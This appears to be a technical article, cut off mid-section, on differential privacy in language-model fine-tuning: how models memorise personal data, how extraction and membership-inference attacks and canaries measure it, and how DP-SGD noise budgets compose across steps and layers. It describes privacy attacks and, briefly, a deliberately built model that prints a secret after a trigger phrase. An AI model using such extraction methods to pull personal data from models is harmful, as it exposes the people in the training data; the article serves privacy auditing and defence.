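# Splitting a Differential-Privacy Budget Across Steps and Layers in Language-Model Fine-Tuning, and What the Model Memorises

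## Memorised personal data and training with differential privacy

A language model fine-tuned on a company's emails can memorise and reproduce an employee's phone number. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 33,508 emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse. One employee's signature appears in 310 of those emails. When prompted with the employee's name, office number and area code, the large version of GPT-2, fine-tuned without any privacy protection, correctly wrote the other seven digits of the phone number. It could not do so before fine-tuning, so the number came from the emails.

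A language model is first pre-trained on an enormous body of text, from which it learns general language. A bank or a hospital can then fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on a smaller collection of its own records, so that it can sort customer queries or draft follow-up plans for patients. At every step, the training program computes the gradient, a list of how each weight should change to predict a handful of records slightly better, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A record containing a phone number affects the weights in the same way as any other record.

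Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The training program caps each record's influence on every update and adds random noise to mask what remains, so that the privacy loss over the whole run stays within a set total, called the privacy budget. The program can divide this budget unevenly, adding more noise early than late or more to some layers than to others, and still keep the same total.

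Many experiments on this subject use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning changes every weight, whereas LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside a chosen weight matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, which is the inner width of the two thin matrices, B and A together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Training so few weights gives little protection by itself. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) found extreme memorisation of a planted secret under both LoRA and full fine-tuning when they trained without noise.

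### What counts as memorisation

A model has memorised a record if it behaves differently on that record because the record was in its training data. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) expresses this causal effect as a difference between two training runs, one with the record and one with another record in its place. Each resulting model gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it handles the record, such as the probability it gives to the true next word. The record's counterfactual memorisation is the average gap in score between the two runs.

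When asked to continue a phrase like "please send an email to", a model nearly always produces something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. Counting these outputs without comparing them to the training data can therefore overstate memorisation. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) checks every output against the training data for this reason. Its test prompted GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, 5,000 times with a blank email header, and the replies contained on average 374 distinct addresses that occur in the Enron emails in GPT-J's pre-training data.

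Attacks also differ in what they reveal. An attacker may make the model reproduce a secret string, as with the phone number, or infer an attribute, such as a person's diagnosis, from answers that don't copy any sentence from the training data. Detecting membership reveals only that a certain record was in the training set, but that is sensitive if the set consists of a cancer clinic's patients.

Success at one of these does not imply success at another. Che and colleagues construct a model that prints a secret in full after a reserved trigger phrase, yet on the secret record's own text gives exactly the same probabilities as a model that never saw it. Any test based only on how well the model predicts the record will therefore miss the memorisation. They also construct the reverse case, in which the record measurably changes the model's predictions but nobody can extract the true words, because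 they are mixed with equally likely decoys. Both models were built deliberately, and whether ordinary training produces anything like the decoy model is an open question.

### How testers measure it

Testers rarely know which real secrets a model is likely to give away, so they plant made-up ones, called canaries. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, added four-digit codes to the signatures of synthetic emails. After training they had the model score all 10,000 possible codes and noted the rank r of the true one. Its exposure is

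exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(r).

With 10,000 candidates, a code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29 bits, the maximum. A code ranked hundredth has 6.64 bits, and one halfway down the list has 1. A code that the model never saw has a random rank, so its median exposure is 1 bit and its mean is about 1.4. The maximum depends on the number of candidates. It is about 19.9 bits for the six-digit identity number in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025), and just under 10 for Du and colleagues, who rank the secret among 1,000 strings that the model itself generates. Six bits can therefore be a strong signal in one study and a middling one in another. The model may not write even a first-ranked code when prompted, so Schwarzschild and colleagues test for that separately.

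Verbatim completion tests whether a model has memorised a real secret from its training text, rather than a planted one. The tester gives the model the text that precedes the secret and checks whether it continues with the secret exactly. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran this test on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from pre-training data. Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, completed 13.6 per cent of them, and the smallest Pythia model completed 2.7 per cent. Hu and colleagues sample ten continuations for each secret and record the fraction that reproduce it.

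The natural prefix may not be the prompt that works best. The adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a secret by the length of the shortest prompt, of any kind, that makes the model produce it. If a prompt of 8 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) makes the model produce a signature block of 32 tokens, the ratio is 4. A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the secret is stored in the weights, since the prompt is too short to contain it. Because nobody can try every prompt, Hu and colleagues ran an automated search three times per secret and kept the shortest prompt it found, so the true ratio may be higher than the one they report.

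The attribute-inference test uses TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. The tester asks what genre a given author writes in, samples ten answers, and counts a success if any of them names the right genre. Some successes are guesses. The model scored 0.135 before it was trained on the dataset, so only the part of a score above 0.135 can count as leakage.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record scores it, often by how well the model predicts its text, and declares it a member of the training set if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a tester tries this on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with a threshold so strict that only 10 non-members pass. If 150 members pass, the attack has a true-positive rate of 15 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which averages over all thresholds and equals 0.5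 for guessing. An attack that is nearly certain about a few people but useless on most can still have an AUC close to 0.5, and measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is meant to detect such an attack.

### What fine-tuned models retain

Older work tied memorisation mainly to model size and repetition in the data. The 2026 fine-tuning experiments found that repetition still matters, but that whether the model needs to store the secret matters more. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on customer queries to a bank, with a planted reference code in each canary. The answer the model had to learn always included the code. When they blacked the code out of the query, 16 appearances were enough to raise median exposure to its maximum. When they left it visible, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, about what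 chance would give. The model had learned to copy the code from the query, and when shown a query with a different code, it wrote that code every time. A phone number that a model must predict from a name alone is like the blacked-out code, because the model can't copy it from the input.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examined names that appear in the input but that the task never requires the model to write. Its data included 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Prompted with the 50 preceding tokens, Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, completed one patient-record name correctly before fine-tuning and one after. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but covered only 15 distinct names each time. In the 12-billion-parameter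 version of Google's Gemma 3, the count fell from 90 to 70. A name's frequency in the training data explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often it was produced. Exact recall of incidental names therefore seems rare in these models, but repetition alone is a poor guide to which names are at risk.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy compares what could have come out of training with and without one record. Let M be the whole randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by the addition or removal of a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

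Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy guarantees that including one record makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose S is the set of trained models that can complete a certain phone number, and training without a given email produces such a model 1 per cent of the time. With the email included, a budget of ε = 1 allows at most 2.7 per cent, plus δ. Hu and colleagues set δ to n^−1.1 for n training records, which is about one in 95,000 for their Enron data. The guarantee covers one record, here one email, so it is much weaker for a number that appears in 310 emails. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, stresses that the guarantee is worst-case and holds whatever else the attacker knows.

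The same definition limits membership inference. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses it as a constraint on an attacker's false alarms and missed detections, so the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, ε = 2 caps the true-positive rate at about 7.4 per cent. At ε = 8, a common choice in fine-tuning, e^ε is 2,981, and the guarantee allows almost any true-positive rate at that same false-positive rate.

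### One step of DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents DP-SGD, an algorithm that controls the influence of each record at every training update. Training a neural network normally and adding noise to the finished weights would be simpler, but the paper explains why this fails. Nobody has a useful bound on how much one record can change those weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

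A toy version has 400 emails and a model with two weights. The program first samples a batch by including each email with probability 1/100, which gives four emails on average. (Much fine-tuning software instead shuffles the data and splits it into batches, which does not quite match what the privacy calculation assumes.) If the batch contains four emails, the program computes a separate gradient for each. It then clips the gradients, scaling any that is longer than the clipping norm C, here 1, down to length 1 without changing its direction.

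| Email | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 4 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.4, 1.2). The program adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate, with standard deviation σ times C, where σ is the noise multiplier. If σ is 0.5, the draws might be 0.4 and −0.4, which changes the sum to (0.8, 0.8). The program divides this by the expected batch size of four to get (0.2, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, it then subtracts 0.02 from each weight to complete the step. It could instead pass the noisy gradient to a more elaborate optimiser such as Adam without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the optimiser uses only numbers that already include the noise.

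Email 1 is the one at risk. Without it, the sum before noise would have been (−0.2, 0.4), exactly 1 away from the sum with it. Clipping guarantees that no email can change the sum by more than C. Since the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the sums with and without email 1 are two standard deviations apart, or 1/σ in general. Somebody who saw only the noisy sum could make a fair guess at whether email 1 was included, but could not be sure. Without clipping, the email would have moved the sum by ten standard deviations, which would have made its presence obvious.

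### Leakage after private training

Measured leakage usually falls much further than the guarantee requires. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), attacks on a small Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA had an AUC close to 0.5 at ε = 10, where the formal guarantee barely limits an attacker. Du and colleagues likewise found that exposure dropped sharply at large privacy budgets, and that membership inference changed little further at smaller ones. These results cover only the attacks that were tried, and a better attack could recover more. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that a Gemma model trained with extremely light noise (a noise multiplier of 1/256) still showed detectable memorisation of canaries it had seen only once each.

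Some of the drop in memorisation under private training may come from making fewer updates rather than from the noise. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, fine-tuned four models of one to three billion parameters on records like those that computer security teams handle. They planted 20 identifiers ten times each and ranked each one among 101 candidates. Mean exposure was between 3.49 and 4.98 bits after ordinary training, and between 1.26 and 2.68 after DP-SGD at ε = 8. But private training normally uses large batches and so makes fewer updates, in this case about 300 instead of 2,400. Training with the same large batches and no noise gave exposures of 1.24 to 3.20, and stopping ordinary training after about 300 updates reproduced, on average, all of that reduction. In two of the four models, exposure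 without noise was already about what random ranks would give, so noise could not reduce it further. In the other two, the further drop with noise was too small to be statistically significant. Comparisons of ways to split a privacy budget need to check for the same confound, because a change in the noise often comes with a change in how much the model learns.

Usefulness also has to be measured separately. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products that did not exist when its pre-training data ended. When the model wrote articles on those AI topics, the sources supported 37.7 per cent of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8, compared with 32.9 per cent before any fine-tuning. On science topics,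 the private model at ε = 16 often had better perplexity, the usual score for how well a model predicts text, than the ordinarily fine-tuned model, but its articles were less accurate. A model can therefore be trained within its privacy budget and score well on perplexity, yet still have learned few of the facts in its training data.

### Splitting the budget over steps and layers

Abadi and colleagues noted that the clipping norm and the noise can change from step to step and differ between layers of the network, but they kept both constant in their own experiments.

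Each training step releases information about the same data. A run of 300 steps in effect publishes 300 noisy sums, each with fresh noise and a fresh draw of emails. An observer who saw all of them could average away some of the noise, so the privacy loss accumulates across steps, under rules called composition. Standard accounting assumes such an observer, even though often only the final model is released. Splitting the budget across steps means choosing a noise schedule, which sets the noise level for each of the 300 sums.

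Each step releases the gradient for all layers together. One email's gradient is a single vector with a block of numbers for each layer, and an email that is not sampled in a step is absent from every layer. In the toy example, suppose the first weight belongs to a lower layer and the second to an upper one. Email 1 then contributes 0.6 to the lower layer's gradient and 0.8 to the upper layer's, and an observer can combine the evidence from both. Less noise on the lower layer makes the email easier to detect there, so the upper layer needs more noise to compensate.

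Two runs that start from the same model, train on the same emails and end with the same ε and δ may still leak different amounts of personal data if one spreads its noise evenly and the other adds more of it early in training or in certain layers. The budget is only an upper limit on leakage, and both runs may stay well below it. Two studies give some reason to expect a difference. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' email experiments, which used no noise, moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised its median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. Hu and colleagues found that models with the same budget memorised very different amounts when the batch size, learning rate or number of steps differed. Neither group varied the noise across steps or layers within a run.

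## How privacy costs add up over training steps

Dividing a privacy budget among 300 training steps requires a rule for calculating their combined privacy loss. The simplest rule, basic composition, adds the steps' ε values and, separately, their δ values. Three steps with ε = 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have a total ε of 0.5. The ε values add because the probabilities of independent outputs multiply. If one record can make each of two outputs at most e^0.1 times as likely, it can make the pair at most e^0.2 times as likely.

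Adding up ε over a long run gives a bound too weak to be useful. At ε = 0.1 per step, 300 steps add up to ε = 30, which allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that this rule cannot be improved if δ must be 0, but also that the worst case is very rare. In one example, a program releases several numbers with Laplace noise, which is more sharply peaked than Gaussian noise. The evidence that a particular record was in the data reaches its maximum only if every noise draw is positive. With 20 numbers, that happens in about one run in a million, and setting δ to about that size lets us ignore those runs.

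### From adding ε values to exact composition

The sharper rules track the privacy loss, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability with the record to its probability without it. An output that is twice as likely with the record has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and one that is less likely with the record has a negative loss. Losses add over independent steps, so negative losses cancel some of the positive ones.

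A training step with ε = 0.1 reveals the most when its privacy loss is +0.1 with probability 0.525 and −0.1 with probability 0.475. Over 100 such steps, the total privacy loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Basic composition counts every step as +0.1, which gives a total of 10.

Advanced composition takes the cancelling into account. In Steinke's version, steps that satisfy differential privacy with budgets ε_1 to ε_T (and no δ of their own) together satisfy (ε, δ) for any δ above zero, with

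ε = ½ Σ ε_t² + √(2 ln(1/δ) · Σ ε_t²).

With δ at one in a million, a composition rule based on the squares of the steps' ε values gives a total ε of 10.6 for 300 steps at ε = 0.1 each, compared with 30 under basic composition. Below about 30 such steps, basic composition gives the lower total. Because the first rule squares each ε, uneven splits give a higher total than even splits with the same sum. For example, 100 steps at 0.1 give a total of 5.8, while 50 steps at 0.15 and 50 at 0.05 give 6.5.

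Advanced composition is still only an upper bound. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact guarantee for steps with equal budgets. The step that reveals the most is randomised response, a biased coin flip that gives the true answer to "was the record there?" with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The output of any other step with the same ε can be simulated by processing the result of that flip, so no other step reveals more. (If the step also has a δ, the flip reveals the answer outright with probability δ.) After k flips, the privacy loss depends only on the number of true answers, so the exact guarantee is a short sum of binomial probabilities. In numerical comparisons in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015), the exact theorem gave an ε 30 to 40 per cent lower than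 the original form of advanced composition.

The theorem of Kairouz and colleagues also holds when each step depends on the outputs of earlier ones. Training requires this because each gradient depends on the weights produced by previous noisy updates.

Unequal budgets make the exact calculation much harder. A true answer at a step with ε = 0.3 is stronger evidence than one at a step with ε = 0.1, so counting the true answers is no longer enough. Murtagh and Vadhan's exact formula adds up a term for every subset of the steps, and 300 steps have about 10^90 subsets. They proved that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula and almost certainly rules out an efficient exact method. It stays that hard even if every δ is zero and the ε values add up to a small constant. However, they also adapted a method for counting solutions to knapsack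 problems, which can approximate the true ε to any chosen accuracy in a reasonable time. They built this method into a tool that helps researchers divide a budget among the statistics they publish.

The difficulty arises because the formula uses only ε_t and δ_t for each step. In DP-SGD, we also know that the noise is Gaussian and how large it is relative to the clipping norm. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, point out that advanced composition overstates the privacy loss even for releasing several numbers with equal Gaussian noise. Working directly with the Gaussian distribution avoids both the overstatement and the hard counting problem.

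### Two rules for Gaussian noise

Suppose for now that every step uses every record. A record then shifts the noisy sum in one step of DP-SGD by at most 1/σ standard deviations. If it shifts the sum by the full amount, the privacy loss is Gaussian, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². In the toy example with σ = 0.5, the mean and standard deviation are both 2. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so the total loss after any number of steps is also Gaussian, and its mean is the sum of the means for each step. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in an earlier paper also called *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proved that this holds when the noise differs from step to step.

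Bun and Steinke turned this into an accounting rule, zero-concentrated differential privacy. A procedure has cost ρ if its privacy loss Z satisfies

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every t ≥ 0.

A Gaussian variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ satisfies this with equality, so the definition requires that large losses be about as rare as they are for that Gaussian. A single step of DP-SGD has cost 1/(2σ²), the step charge, and the charges of successive steps add:

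ρ = Σ 1/(2σ_t²).

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe the same cost as a guessing game. An attacker sees one number, which comes either from a standard Gaussian or from a copy shifted by μ, and must say which. A procedure has cost μ if detecting the record from its output is at least as hard as that. They regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline, and at μ = 6 the guarantee promises almost nothing. One step has μ = 1/σ, and *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) gives the rule for combining steps, which for DP-SGD is

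μ² = Σ 1/σ_t².

For these Gaussian steps μ² is therefore always 2ρ, and either number determines the whole privacy profile. Dong and colleagues give it exactly, with Φ(x) for the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At μ = 1, the run satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0.127, ε = 2 with δ = 0.021, and ε = 4.38 with δ = 10^−5. Bun and Steinke's simpler conversion from ρ, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives ε = 5.30 for the same run at δ = 10^−5. This value is valid but less exact, so two papers using different conversions can report different values of ε for identical noise.

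Since the profile depends only on the sum, a program can move noise between steps without changing the guarantee. Here are two schedules for a four-step run:

| Step | Even schedule: σ² | Step charge | Uneven schedule: σ² | Step charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Total ρ | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

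Both schedules have ρ = 0.5 and μ = 1, and so the same δ at every ε. In the even schedule, the record shifts each sum by half a standard deviation, and the four shifts form a vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) of length 1. In the uneven schedule, the vector is (0.354, 0.354, 0.5, 0.707), which also has length 1. An attacker who sees all four sums can combine them in the best proportions, and the success of that attack depends only on the vector's length. This describes the worst-case record, whose clipped gradient has length C at every step. An email with a long gradient early in training and a short one later has vectors of different lengths under the two schedules, so they don't protect it equally.

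In these rules, the clipping norm and the noise affect the charge only through the noise multiplier σ, so halving both leaves the charge unchanged. The charge also depends on what counts as a change of one record. *When to Spend Privacy* (Biccari and Song, 2026) compares datasets in which one record is replaced, rather than added or removed. A replacement can change the clipped sum by 2C, which quadruples the step charge and doubles μ. The paper also states that choosing an uneven schedule uses no extra privacy budget if the designer fixes it before training, using only information independent of the private data. If a program consults the private data to choose the schedule, that choice also uses privacy budget and needs its own accounting.

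### Random batches make unevenness cost more

In practice most steps leave a given email out. The toy example draws its batches by Poisson sampling, in which each record joins independently with probability p, there 1/100. The email then contributes to about one step in 100, and an observer doesn't know which. This uncertainty lowers the privacy cost, an effect known as amplification by sampling. Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Differential-Privacy Preserving SGD*, extended an existing approximation for equal noise to steps with different noise levels:

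μ_total ≈ p · √( Σ (e^(1/σ_t²) − 1) ).

The paper uses μ_t where this formula has 1/σ_t, because its σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise itself and its μ_t is the clipping norm divided by σ_t. With 300 steps, σ = 1 and p = 1/100, μ_total is about 0.23. If every step used the email, μ_total would be 17.3.

The exponential comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a noisy sum is with the record than without it. Let x be the component of the noisy sum along the record's gradient, in standard deviations of the noise. Without the record, x is a standard Gaussian. With the record, x shifts by 1/σ with probability p. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − p + pY, where Y = e^(x/σ − 1/(2σ²)). When the record is absent, Y has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the ratio has mean 1 and variance p²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). If p is small, the logarithm of the ratio has nearly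 the same variance. Over many steps, these variances add up to μ_total², and the central limit theorem makes the sum of the log ratios nearly Gaussian.

With sampling, two schedules with the same Σ 1/σ_t² can have different values of μ_total. If a run starts with 1/σ² = 1 at every step, raising it to 1.5 in half the steps and lowering it to 0.5 in the other half increases μ_total by about 9.6 per cent, because each raised step adds 1.76 to the sum under the square root while each lowered step removes only 1.07. Returning to the original budget requires raising every noise multiplier by about 5 per cent. An uneven schedule must improve training enough to make up for this extra noise, which the privacy guarantee cannot tell us.

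The penalty shrinks as the noise increases. Around σ = 3, where 1/σ² is about 0.11, the same relative change raises μ_total by only about 0.7 per cent. When x = 1/σ_t² is small, e^x − 1 is close to x, so the formula approaches p√(Σ 1/σ_t²) and the simple sum rule is nearly accurate. The penalty is therefore worth checking mainly for runs with σ near 1 or below, and for schedules that add much less noise at a few steps than at the rest.

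In the theoretical part of their paper, Du, Li and colleagues replace e^x − 1 with 2x, which is a safe upper bound as long as σ is at least 1 at every step. The bound on total privacy loss then depends only on Σ 1/σ_t², as it does without sampling, which hides the extra privacy loss from using uneven noise across steps.

### Why programs calculate the cost numerically

The approximation is exact only in the limit where the number of steps T goes to infinity and p√T stays constant. Steinke explains that the central limit theorem alone can't prove a privacy guarantee for a real run, because its general error bound leaves an uncertainty in δ of order 1/√T. For 300 steps, that is about 0.06, thousands of times larger than a typical δ. The theorem describes most of the privacy loss distribution well, but a small δ depends on the rare outcomes in the tail.

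The approximation can be badly wrong for a single low-noise step. With p = 1/100 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives μ = 0.073, and a Gaussian with that μ has practically no probability of a privacy loss above 1. The true δ at ε = 1 is about 2.7 × 10^−4, or one in 3,700, because one time in a hundred the batch includes the record and the sum shifts by two standard deviations. At σ = 0.2 the formula instead overstates the privacy loss. It gives μ of about 2,700, which would mean no privacy at all, although an attacker can learn nothing in the 99 per cent of cases where the batch leaves the record out. The formula is meant for the limit of many steps, which a single step is far from, but a long schedule that spends most of its budget in a few low-noise steps has the same problem. The approximation is therefore least reliable for very uneven schedules.

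Du, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may understate the cost. They plotted it beside a Rényi accountant, a program that tracks averages of e^(tZ), as in the definition of ρ above, and overstates the cost. The two curves were close, especially at strong privacy settings, and the team concludes that the true cost lies between them. Their version of ordinary DP-SGD used the same approximation, so the comparison is fair, but the stated values of ε may be slightly too low for both methods.

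Overstating the privacy loss makes the program add more noise than the budget requires. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Du, Li and colleagues reproduced an older method that reduces the noise over time but whose accounting ignores the privacy gained from random sampling. At ε = 0.4 it reached 10.3 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing among ten digits, while ordinary DP-SGD with constant noise reached 91.2 per cent. They attribute the older method's low accuracy to its loose accounting. Comparing two noise schedules therefore means little if each paper calculated ε differently.

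Numerical accountants avoid most of this error by calculating the distribution of the privacy loss directly. For each noise level in the schedule, the program calculates the probability of each possible loss on a fine grid. It then combines the steps by convolution, the operation that gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities, usually with a fast Fourier transform. It can then calculate δ for any ε from the final distribution. If it rounds every loss up to the next grid point, the rounding error can only make the reported δ too high. The same method works when the noise varies between steps. The hardness result of Murtagh and Vadhan doesn't apply, because the accountant uses the loss distribution of each step, not just its ε and δ.

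A privacy accountant calculates the total privacy loss of a given schedule, but a designer usually starts with a budget and needs a schedule that meets it. The usual solution is to fix the schedule's shape and search for the scale. Du, Li and colleagues let μ_t grow by a constant factor at each step, so the designer chooses only the ratio between the last step and the first. A binary search then finds the starting value that makes μ_total match the budget. This search is almost instant with their approximate closed formula, whereas a numerical accountant needs a full calculation for every trial value, which they give as their reason for keeping the approximation. *Dyn-D2P* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same shape for a network of computers that train a model together without a central server.

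### When training uses each record once per epoch

All the formulas for random batches assume Poisson sampling, but much fine-tuning software trains in epochs, which are passes through the dataset that use each record exactly once.

In a single epoch with a fixed, known batch order, an email in the third batch directly affects only the third noisy sum. Later steps start from weights influenced by that sum, but they don't use the email again, and further processing of a noisy result can't reveal more about it. The email's μ is therefore 1/σ_3, regardless of the noise added at other steps. This assumes that removing an email doesn't move the others to different batches. The guarantee has to cover every record, so the step with the least noise determines it. In the four-step example, the even schedule has μ = 0.5, while the uneven one has μ = 0.71 because the last batch has only σ² = 2. The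 extra noise in the first two steps helps the records in those batches but doesn't improve the overall guarantee. Adding up ρ across the steps gives 0.5 for both schedules, which would wrongly suggest that they are equivalent.

When training runs for several epochs with the batches in the same order, each record's privacy loss comes from the one step in each epoch that uses it. Suppose the four steps form two epochs of two batches. Under the uneven schedule, records in the first batch get noise of σ² = 8 and then 4, which gives μ = 0.61, and records in the second get 8 and then 2, which gives μ = 0.79. The even schedule gives μ = 0.71 for every record. Changing the noise only between epochs avoids the imbalance. With σ² = 8 throughout the first epoch and 8/3 throughout the second, every record again has μ = 0.71.

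Entering the average batch size into an accountant for Poisson sampling can give an ε that is too low if training shuffles the data instead. Shuffling hides which step uses each record, but every record is used in each epoch. With 100 steps per epoch, Poisson sampling leaves a given record out of the entire epoch about 37 per cent of the time, so even an attacker who saw the gradient sums without noise would often find no trace of it. The two procedures therefore have different privacy losses, and a guarantee computed for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

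Random allocation makes the analysis manageable. In every epoch, the program sends each record to one of the M steps, chosen at random and independently of the other records. Each record still takes part exactly once per epoch, but batch sizes vary. Random allocation is different from privacy-budget allocation, which sets how much noise each step gets.

Two papers from October 2026 make privacy accounting for random allocation faster. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) covers the general case, in which each user's data is used in k of t steps. It also explains how the calculation differs from ordinary composition, which adds privacy losses. An attacker who doesn't know which step used the record has to average the likelihood ratios of all the possible steps, so random allocation adds the exponentials of the losses instead. A standard accountant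 therefore can't simply convolve the loss distributions.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, derive a bound that needs no accountant. In membership inference on the final model, with members and non-members equally likely beforehand, the attacker is right with probability at most

½ + ¼ · √( (1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1 ),

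where E is the number of epochs. With M = 100, E = 10 and σ = 1.737, this is 0.55. The exponential arises in the same way as under Poisson sampling, as the variance of a likelihood ratio. When M and E both grow in proportion, the two kinds of sampling lead to the same μ. In this example the limiting formula gives an attack accuracy of 0.5395, and the exact worst case is 0.5394. Even so, Ertan and van Dijk warn that the limit certifies nothing for a real run, since nothing guarantees that it errs on the safe side.

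Their simple bound is safe for any number of steps but leads to more noise than necessary. They therefore also found an exact expression for the worst-case attack accuracy, which takes seconds to compute. For a target attack accuracy of 0.55, the simple bound required 14.9 to 25.3 per cent more noise than the exact value. A numerical accountant published earlier in 2026 came within about half a per cent of the exact value, but a single run took between 6.5 minutes and 7.1 hours on one processor core. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, using the exact noise level instead of the simple bound raised accuracy from 85.9 to 87.5 per cent.

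Average accuracy, like the AUC, can be low even when an attack succeeds on a few records. If accuracy is at most 0.55, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most ten percentage points, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent could still identify up to 11 per cent of members. Ertan and van Dijk note that assessing protection at low false-positive rates may require the full curve, which their formula doesn't provide.

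They also keep one noise level throughout training. If σ differs between the steps of an epoch, repeating their variance calculation gives Σ (e^(1/σ_t²) − 1)/M² for that epoch, the same form as under Poisson sampling with p = 1/M. This suggests that uneven noise would carry a similar penalty under random allocation, but their proof doesn't establish a privacy guarantee for such a schedule.

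## Uneven noise across training steps

A privacy accountant can compute whether two noise schedules use the same privacy budget, but choosing between them requires knowing how much harm the noise does at each step. The harm varies because later updates can shrink or enlarge the noise that earlier steps added to the weights.

In a model with a single weight w and a loss of ½hw², the curvature h is how fast the slope changes as w moves. The gradient is hw, so an update with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. The update also multiplies any error that earlier noise added to w by 1 − ηh. Suppose η = 0.1. If h = 5, the error halves at every step. If h = 0, the loss is flat and the error stays the same. If h = −1, the loss curves downwards and the error grows by 10 per cent a step. If h = 30, each update overshoots, so the error doubles and changes sign.

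When training is going well, later updates usually shrink the errors caused by early noise, but no later update corrects the noise from the last step. This is the usual argument for adding less noise towards the end, but it depends on the shape of the loss. Where the loss is flat, early noise does as much damage as late noise, and where errors grow from step to step, it does more.

### The square-root law

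Biccari and Song turn this into a rule for dividing the budget. They measure damage by the tracking error, which is the expected squared distance between the final weights and those that the same run would reach without noise. Suppose the noise is small enough that each update multiplies an existing error by a fixed factor. The noise at different steps is independent and averages zero, so each step then makes its own separate contribution to the damage. Step t contributes a_t/q_t, where q_t = 1/(2σ_t²) is the step charge and

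a_t = η_t² C_t² r_t² / (2B²).

Here B is the batch size, C_t is the clipping norm, and r_t is the product of the factors by which all later updates multiply the error. With many weights, r_t² becomes a sum over all the directions the noise can point.

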